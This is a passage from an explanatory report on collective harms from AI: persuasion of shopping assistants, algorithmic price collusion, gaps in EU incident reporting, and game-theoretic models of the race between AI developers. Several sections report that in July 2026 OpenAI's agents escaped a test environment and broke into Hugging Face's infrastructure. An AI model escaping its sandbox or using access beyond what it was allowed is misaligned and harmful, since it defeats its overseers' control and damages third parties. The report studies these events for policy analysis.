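Customers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects added up, because the platform's choices change how much sellers gain from their own choices. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers can afford more persuasive descriptions, so persuasion steers the assistant towards good products. If it ranks by payment instead, a seller of a poor product can buy the position that the assistant favours. The worst product's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

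Two petrol stations that keep prices high must each resist the temptation to undercut the other. The platform and its sellers face no such temptation, since each profits from the assistant's weakness whatever the other does. The sellers do face something like a social dilemma among themselves, since each has reason to pay for a better position but their profits fall in the simulation.

The size of the harm depends on some strong assumptions. The assistant is a formula, not a language model, and it gives little weight to quality and price. With Affonso's values, it would pick the best of the six products only about 17% of the time based on those two factors alone, hardly better than chance. The platform also earns money only from sellers' payments, so it loses nothing when customers get a bad deal, whereas a real platform could lose those customers to competitors. Newer language models may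 also be less sensitive to position.

Although the harm is large, the remedies look promising. When the assistant judged only quality and price, the extra harm from combining the two strategies fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' tactics still helped customers when payment counted for two-thirds of the ranking, and did harm only when payment alone determined it. Human checks helped less, as customers still lost 15.1% when they overrode half of the assistant's recommendations.

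### What the law covers

US and EU competition law both prohibit rivals from agreeing to keep prices high, whether people or software carry out the agreement. Neither generally prohibits tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without an agreement. Two petrol stations that each buy their own program and let it react to public prices are therefore probably acting legally, even if drivers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

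Firms take on more legal risk when they use shared pricing software. In the United States, tenants and the government sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords based partly on the landlords' private data. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits pressuring another business to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends.

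The EU's leading case concerned Eturas, a booking system that capped discounts at 3% for the travel agencies using it. In 2016 the European Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew of the cap and did not object. Buying a common tool is therefore no defence, but liability still depends on what the firms knew and accepted. The ruling doesn't cover programs that separately learn to match each other's prices, or a platform and sellers that have never discussed an assistant's weaknesses.

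Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Marty and Warin discuss requiring some randomness, banning instant responses to rivals, or making firms in suspicious markets prove that their programs act independently. Simulated tests seem better suited than code review to programs that learn, since these can develop a collusive strategy that nobody wrote into the code.

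A ban on instant responses would address the mechanism directly, but matching a rival's lower price is also a normal part of competition. In the two-station example, the rival would have to wait at least two hours and 40 minutes before matching a price cut for the cut to be profitable, and the rival's customers would pay the higher price in the meantime. The delay would be worthwhile only if it led to enough new price cuts.

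### A failure of competition or of coordination?

One could object that petrol prices don't belong among coordination failures, since collusion fits none of the three types and better communication between the stations would make it worse. The harm is also mostly a transfer. If drivers buy nearly as much petrol at the higher price, most of what they lose goes to the stations, so the two groups together lose little.

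The objection is right about the sellers but leaves out a problem among drivers, who would benefit as a group if more of them compared prices. Each driver who switches to a cheaper station makes price cuts slightly more profitable, which can lower prices even for drivers who never check. Drivers aren't paid for that benefit to others, and a cent a litre saves only 50 cents on a 50-litre tank, so many don't bother. A navigation app that pointed out cheap stations along the route could make switching effortless and so increase the share of drivers who do it. But because pricing programs respond in minutes, the app would probably have to be combined with some limit on how fast rival stations can react.

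## What European regulators can see

Researchers could measure the rise in German petrol margins because every station had to report its prices, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Few other harms of this kind leave such a record. The European Union has some of the world's most extensive rules on AI and online platforms, so it is a good test of whether a legal system can detect harm that no single actor causes. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that the EU's legal system mostly cannot detect such harm.

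### Lawful choices that add up

The argument starts from ordinary design decisions. A user pauses on a weight-loss video, the platform's algorithm treats the pause as interest, and more extreme videos follow. An online shop's algorithm shows more urgent "buy now, pay later" offers because they attract clicks, and fewer comparisons of long-term cost. No single video or offer breaks the law or does much harm. Such choices, repeated across millions of people for years, may change what a population buys or believes.

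EU law mostly applies where there is a defective product, illegal content or an injured person. According to Kommerskollegium, slow, widespread effects escape it because they are hard to define, prove and attribute to anyone. Responsibility is also divided between authorities that check products and authorities that supervise platforms, and none has a clear mandate to deal with long-term effects on society.

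The analysis is stronger on the law than on the size of the harm. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much filter bubbles matter and that there is little evidence of effects on trade. It also combines two problems that need different treatment. A platform that makes a million recommendations is one actor, so a regulator can order it to change its algorithm. When several firms' pricing programs react to one another, changing one program may not remove the harm, and it is possible that no firm has done anything wrong. European law is better equipped for the first problem than for the second.

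### Platforms that assess their own risks

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering harm from lawful conduct. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and take steps to reduce them. These risks include damage to elections, public security, mental health and the well-being of children. A risk can count even if it comes from a legal design that works as intended.

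In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos, because the rewards might be addictive, especially for children. In August, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. This case was relatively easy because one company could remove one feature. Kommerskollegium complains that the law sets no threshold at which a gradual effect that involves nothing illegal requires action.

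Another limit is that each company assesses only its own service. The students who would have paid for a campus-wide TikTok shutdown were partly responding to one another's choices, and some might have moved together to another app. An assessment by TikTok alone could miss much of that. Google Maps also counts as a very large platform, but traffic jams in mountain villages don't clearly fit any of the listed risks, unless noise and fumes count as a public health risk.

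Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. They object that legislation sometimes attributes the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that both laws overlook interactions among AI agents. They propose looking for risk at four levels: in a single model, among several models, where a model is built into a platform, and where an institution relies on a model. Petrol stations' pricing programs would belong to the second level, where a company can't assess the risk by testing its own product.

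### What researchers have obtained

The Digital Services Act also gives researchers studying systemic risks a right to request data from very large platforms. They can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data, which could include records of what an algorithm recommended and to whom.

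Before that date, researchers could use the Act to get only public data, and even that was difficult. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting data so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Much of what is known about collective harm therefore comes from other sources. The TikTok study paid students to take part, the search experiment relied on a browser extension, and Google ran its own traffic trial.

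Internal data would be most useful for harms that arise within one platform. For example, researchers could check whether an algorithm shows children increasingly extreme videos. To find out whether people who leave one app move to another, they would need matching data from both companies. The right of access covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it doesn't extend to petrol stations or trading firms.

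### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Critics writing in early 2026 expected this duty to begin that August. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include incident reporting according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Even if Article 73's own start date did not change, the article would have little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect. The table combines the dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, with those for the Digital Services Act.

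| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | 2023 |
| Give approved researchers internal data | Very large platforms and search engines | October 2025 |
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of those models | August 2025 |
| Meet the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Mainly the systems' providers | December 2027 |
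| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly the systems' providers | August 2028 |

The duty on developers of general-purpose models has already led to at least one report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI informed the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. These events were serious, but they are also the easiest kind to see because the developer, the victim and the date are known.

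### Why crowding may not count as an incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Higher petrol prices are not on this list, and petrol pricing software is not a high-risk use under the Act. A navigation app that only tries to save drivers time is probably not a high-risk use either. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger people.

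Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident involving an AI system is a cause of harm if, without the incident, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred." A system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or as well as its provider stated.

Suppose the 47 agents, out of 50, that took the same road in the two-road experiment were driving real cars, their systems counted as high-risk, and the jam delayed an ambulance whose patient died. If one of those agents had chosen the other road, the trip on the crowded road would have taken 93.6 minutes instead of 95.2, so the patient would probably still have died. If all the agents ran on one provider's system, an investigator could reasonably call that system the cause. If they came from ten providers, the road might still have jammed without any one provider's agents, and no provider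 would clearly have to report the death. A lawyer could answer that each agent made the jam slightly longer and so changed its "concrete form", but then all ten providers would have to report a death that none of them could have prevented.

Each agent might also have worked as intended. But the Commission's draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident, which might cover the crowding.

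The harm from the shared hiring algorithm falls more clearly outside the Act's reporting rules, even though the Act covers CV-sorting software as high-risk. If two firms use the same accurate tool and both hire slightly weaker staff as a result, the tool has not malfunctioned or violated anyone's rights. The firms would have something to report only if the tool also caused a kind of harm the Act lists, for example by excluding applicants because of their ethnicity.

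One part of the Act mentions "collective interests", and the draft gives environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples. Providers must report a "widespread infringement" of such interests within two days if the event also qualifies as a serious incident. A widespread infringement covers only acts or omissions that break EU law, so it excludes lawful choices that add up to the same damage.

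### A proposal to include interactions

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance covers only single systems and single occurrences. They want it to state that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, and to include harm that builds up over many occurrences. They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact.

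The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already defines an AI incident as an event "or series of events" involving "one or more AI systems", and includes harm to communities. The Commission's draft guidance quotes this definition in a footnote and says that EU reporting should follow the OECD's approach where possible. But guidance can only interpret the Act, which refers to "an AI system".

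The change would help less than the critics' examples suggest. They cite German fuel prices and the flash crash of 2010, but even the revised guidance would not make these reportable, because the high-risk list does not include petrol pricing or share trading. Some of their other examples involve deliberate attacks, which are a different problem. Reports from outsiders may be the most valuable part of the proposal. Each provider sees only its own system, so a traffic authority or a researcher may be the first to notice a pattern across systems.

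The 2026 amendment could also help regulators connect reports from different companies. Orrick says that the AI Office will now supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It will also receive serious incident reports from the providers of these systems. A single office is more likely than many national ones to notice that several companies have reported the same kind of problem, provided each company recognises its part in the problem as an incident.

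### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Public databases of AI incidents do not depend on companies' reports, but they can also miss harm from the combined behaviour of many AI systems. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) analysed cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. It counted an event as AI harm only if the harm was directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. This rule excludes speculation, but it also makes harm from many systems acting together hard to include.

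The database relies on journalists, so it contains too many striking or topical events and probably too few dull ones. Hoffmann also points out that some harms, such as students' overreliance on AI, rarely appear as separate incidents. A parent who buys a chatbot subscription because other families have one creates no incident, even if all the families would prefer a ban.

Counting harms is also not enough to show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that this also requires knowing how often people use a system, and that this number is usually missing. If a system's users report 100 harms from a million uses one year and 200 harms from three million uses the next, the number of reported harms doubles but the rate per use falls by a third.

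| | Reports | Uses | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 1 million | 100 |
| Second year | 200 | 3 million | 67 |

Reports have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third. If people had also become twice as likely to report a harm, the true rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Someone who saw only the number of reports would conclude that the system had become more dangerous.

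Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. In hiring, almost every large US company uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI influences. In medicine, it isn't even clear what to count. If ten patients were harmed in a hospital where AI produced 100,000 outputs, advised on 5,000 decisions and played some part in 1,000 stays, the rate would be one in 10,000 outputs, one in 500 decisions or one in 100 stays.

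Coordination failures add a difficulty that Santoro does not discuss, because the harm from each use can depend on how many other people use the same thing. If each car on a road delays every other car by 12 seconds, ten cars lose about two minutes each and 100 cars lose about 20 minutes each. Ten times as many trips cause about 100 times as much total delay, although no car or app has become any worse. A safety test with few users would therefore badly underestimate the harm at full adoption.

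Regulators would therefore need to measure outcomes across a whole market as well as errors by each system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) finds no single set of tools for doing this. Most AI tests check a model's immediate output, such as whether an answer is correct, but do not follow what happens after people act on it. The paper calls for tests in ordinary use, designed with the people affected.

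### Enforcing old rules or adding a new duty

One reply is that existing consumer, competition and platform law would be enough if authorities enforced it. The TikTok Lite case supports this view, as does the European court ruling that travel agencies could be liable for a shared discount cap. Kommerskollegium asks regulators to treat recommendation algorithms and addictive design as central risks under the Digital Services Act and to apply the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently, but it proposes no new legislation. The European Commission is less confident, stating on its *AI Act* page that existing laws offer some protection but do not adequately address the particular challenges of AI.

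Better enforcement helps where someone has broken a rule, including the duty to assess risks. It does little about petrol stations whose pricing programs separately learn to match price cuts, because this is generally legal. Germany went further in November 2023 by allowing its competition authority to order remedies when a sector inquiry shows that competition is seriously and persistently disrupted, even if no company has broken the law.

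A general duty to prevent diffuse harm would be much harder to apply. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies already complain that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is vague, even though it refers to concrete harms such as deaths and damaged property. A platform told to avoid "cognitive" harm could not know when it had done enough. An authority with power over lawful but socially harmful content could also misuse that power. In Kommerskollegium's comparison of legal systems, China has the greatest capacity to intervene against such content, but it exercises that capacity through state control without due process.

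A duty to provide data would be easier to define. Regulators could require navigation companies to report how much traffic they send down each street, or trading platforms to report the total trades that AI systems place. A company would know whether it had complied, without having to judge how much of a collective harm it had caused. Regulators could then look for patterns that no single company can see. They could also keep the data confidential, so that rivals' programs could not use it the way they can use Germany's petrol database.

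## The race between AI developers

People inside an industry can sometimes foresee a collective harm that regulators may struggle to see from outside. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Yet they also said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..."

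The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Like the hockey players who would not have minded a league rule on helmets, they wanted someone else to make a choice that nobody would make alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By mid-September, the website listed 1,386 names.

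### From the statement to the White House accord

Before the statement appeared, OpenAI had paused its model training once on its own, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry may have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

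In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slower pace across the whole industry. Amodei argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the break-in showed what a more capable group of agents might do if it were just as hard to control. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about such dangers from the models of that time, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

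Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two depend on what others do.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Sam Altman agreed that the companies need to pace development of the most capable AI systems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

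On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

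### A race in which only the winner's care counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams that each want to be first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of care *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how much care the losers took.

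A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of care, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its care by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

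*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at full care if this formula gives more than 1. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a care level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

If all five teams took full care, each would have an expected payoff of 0.20, compared with 0.08 in equilibrium. But if only one team lowered its care from 1 to 0.9, it would win 25% of the time instead of 20%, and its payoff would rise to 0.225. A promise of full care would therefore not hold without some penalty for breaking it.

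The next table gives the probability of disaster under the paper's formulas when *µ* = 2, meaning that capability can add up to two points to a team's score and dropping all care adds one.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
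| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding more teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous. Each team is then less likely to win, so it expects to suffer from its own carelessness less often, while being less careful still improves its chances as much as before. Hostility between teams adds to the danger by making defeat worse.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities is dangerous because it shows teams when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by being careless. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a team that leads the second team by 0.3 chooses a care level of 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%.

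There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk, because only weak teams are careless and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers risk than for estimating any real risk, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e*. It also assumes that teams choose their level of care only once and cannot react to each other or make agreements.

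Gan considers three companies competing while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario, so the comparison shows only how much a common rule could matter if the danger were that great.

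Two forces push the companies in Gan's model to move fast. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, much as each firm in the layoff model loses only part of the sales its layoffs cost the industry. Each company also wants the commercial prize for arriving early. The prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over removing the prize before the other force and after it.

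### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make a company more likely to take care in developing AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time.

- It trusts its rivals to take care too.
- It gains a lot if everyone takes care.
- It loses little if it takes care and its rivals do not.
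- It gains little by cutting corners while its rivals take care.
- It loses a lot if everyone cuts corners.

If *p* is the probability that a rival takes care, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the payoffs in the last four conditions, in that order, a company takes care when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

In the opening example of two firms that could test carefully or rush, this threshold for *p* was two-thirds. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one unit in favor of careful testing lowers it to one half, so trust and payoffs can partly substitute for each other.

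Ordinary regulation and liability make it less profitable to cut corners. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety even though they gain by being first. An industry can sometimes police itself, but self-policing seems to need the backing of a regulator. The US nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better record than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government agency can punish nuclear operators that ignore the inspectors.

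Cooperation also becomes harder when the leading companies are close together, because each gains more by cheating. It is harder too when progress is so fast that companies have few chances to build trust or retaliate, and Amodei's account of the summer of 2026 suggests that this problem has become worse. The July break-in may have helped cooperation, however, by making the losses from everyone's haste easier to imagine.

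### Social dilemma or assurance problem?

Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan argues that AI development is a social dilemma if certain payoff conditions hold, and rates it as harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight criteria. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, think rational states face a trust dilemma (also called an assurance problem) because a race raises the risk of war and loss of control for everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds on their argument.

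The disagreement is about whether a company would still race if it were certain that its rivals would slow down. The endorsements of Amodei's essay cannot settle this, because companies want everyone to slow down, and have reason to say so, whether or not they would race in that situation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between two AI firms, where the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

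A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own AI improves and falls at rate *β* as its rival's AI improves. The outcome depends on how *α* and *β* compare with *λ*, the risk of disaster per unit of time during a race. In the paper's example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

| Risk of disaster while racing | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | below 0.5 | Racing |
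| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α* | above 1 | Pacing |

In the middle range of risk, both firms prefer pacing but may fail to reach it, so this is an assurance problem. At low risk, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no coordination problem between themselves. Racing may still be a serious problem for the rest of society, because the firms count their own lost profits but not the harm to anyone else. Promises between the firms would not help, and a government would have to make them pay for the danger or forbid it.

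The firms in the model do not face a pure prisoner's dilemma because they watch each other and can resume racing at any time. The threat of a race therefore deters each firm from speeding up, as a fine would. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

The threat weakens if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh also model a delay before rivals can see the AI a firm has developed internally. If the risk is intermediate, pacing may survive only when this delay is short. With a constant risk of 0.9 and the paper's other parameter values, pacing fails once a firm can secretly build a lead that would raise its profit by more than about 84%. Evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay.

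Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safer because the teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to enforce restraint, so the two findings only seem to contradict each other. Information about rivals' progress is therefore most dangerous when there is no agreement it could help enforce. It may also be safer to publish whether companies are keeping to a limit than exactly how far each has got.

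*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race game responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, which fits an assurance problem. But those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Although the game had none of the money or institutions of a real AI company, the result suggests that developers who are behind would be the hardest to persuade to slow down.

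In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms solve this problem when the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and only after that do they both pace themselves. Real companies in the lead may not like this solution. Amodei, by contrast, wants pacing "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." A deal that froze everyone's position would suit the leading companies, but those behind would have good reason to refuse it.

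### When one company slows down alone

OpenAI's pause in July shows that a company can stop temporarily without immediately failing. It is weaker evidence that companies would slow down for the common good, because a company that has just lost control of its own agents has private reasons to stop and fix the problem. A better test would be whether a company that had suffered no incident would pause for a long time, and whether its rivals would then slow down too.

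Theory gives limited hope for such a pause. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a pause leads to lasting safety if the rival also paces itself after catching up. If the rival keeps racing, the firm that paused has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In the paper's example, this lowers the firm's payoff from 0.345 to 0.340, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. If the rival never slows down, a leader would gain from a brief pause only in the high-risk range.

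Some companies have tried to solve this by tying their promises to what rivals do. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI before it did. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is a promise of low enmity towards some rivals, though OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

Anthropic's safety policy is a more recent example. According to the web page *What's Happening Now*, the new version commits the company to matching its rivals' safety efforts but restricts it much less than the old one did. The page is unsigned, so it is weak evidence.

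A company's promise to match its rivals' care can help in an assurance problem, and it protects the company from being the only careful one. But if every company only matches the rest, any level of care can persist, including a very low one. Matching raises standards only if one company raises its own first and the others can see it. If companies promise to be only as careful as the average, rather than at least as careful as their most careful rival, one reckless newcomer could lower everyone's standards.

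### Staying ahead or competing on safety

If the winner's care determines the probability of disaster, a careful company has a serious argument for not slowing down at all. Suppose its care level would be 0.8 and its closest rival's 0.4. If the careful company gives up first place to that rival, the probability of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. The argument is stronger if the rival is a hostile government, which might misuse even an AI that works perfectly. Amodei, who opposes a full pause, writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

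The argument holds only if the careful developer can win while staying more careful than its rival. In a close race, it may have to cut its care to 0.4 or less to stay ahead, and then its winning does not make anyone safer. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. Two companies that distrust each other's standards will both race, although at least one of them is wrong to think it is more careful.

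Amodei argues that companies can compete on safety as well as speed, which he calls a "Race to the Top." Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them. It also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

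This could work even in a social dilemma, because it changes the payoffs. If care attracts scarce researchers, it speeds a company up as well as slowing it down. But this rewards only care that outsiders can see and value. Customers usually cannot judge how safe an AI system is, as Askell and colleagues point out, and much of the danger falls on people who are not customers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its standards are far too low. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company has more influence on others' safety but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can have some of this influence from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead. Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's recruiting,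 and nobody has measured whether the safety gains outweigh the extra speed.

### Who should set the pace

Some critics distrust a slowdown led by the companies that are ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to shape rules in their own favour.

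There are grounds to suspect commercial motives. Rules that a leading company already follows are easy for it to keep and can burden newcomers. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a global pause mechanism came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, sees a different commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be a good sales pitch.

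But Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a company in a social dilemma or an assurance problem can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. The details of Amodei's proposal are more informative. He wants a federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would be more likely to ask for a single weak law that overrode the states.

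*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a stronger case by accepting that Amodei is sincere. Karpf is concerned that companies abandon good intentions when they become inconvenient, and notes that Amodei is not worried enough to postpone selling shares. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company that invites them in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose fines. Evaluators without that backing depend on the company's goodwill, and if they earn far less than the people they check, they may hope for a job at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company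 Enron.

Sacks and Karpf therefore share a suspicion but want nearly opposite things. Sacks fears that government rules will protect the leading companies, while Karpf fears that those companies will regulate themselves. Karpf's remedy fits the models better, since a social dilemma requires a penalty that a company cannot switch off. Amodei moved in the same direction in November by calling for legislation, though it remains unclear who would write it.

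### Competition law and China

Competition law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow development, even if they trusted each other. It generally forbids rivals to hold back a product together, because doing so harms customers. An agreement to slow down could look like this kind of collusion, and it might save the companies money as well as reduce danger. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

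The difficulty is probably smaller for common safety standards than for limits on speed. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree to take care and still compete on research, and that competition law exists to protect competition that benefits consumers. A race that ends in unsafe products does not benefit them. But a court would have to tell a sincere safety agreement from a cartel, and companies may not want to take the risk. Legislation would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

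American law cannot bind Chinese developers, and Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. With a six-month lead, for instance, American companies could together spend up to six months on extra safety work before an unrestrained Chinese rival caught up. He would protect the lead with export controls on China while seeking an agreement on safety. The two governments have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

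Some measures that would slow the race between domestic AI companies could weaken their country's position against foreign rivals. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published everything they learned about building more capable AI would slow to the best common pace, since none could get ahead, but foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

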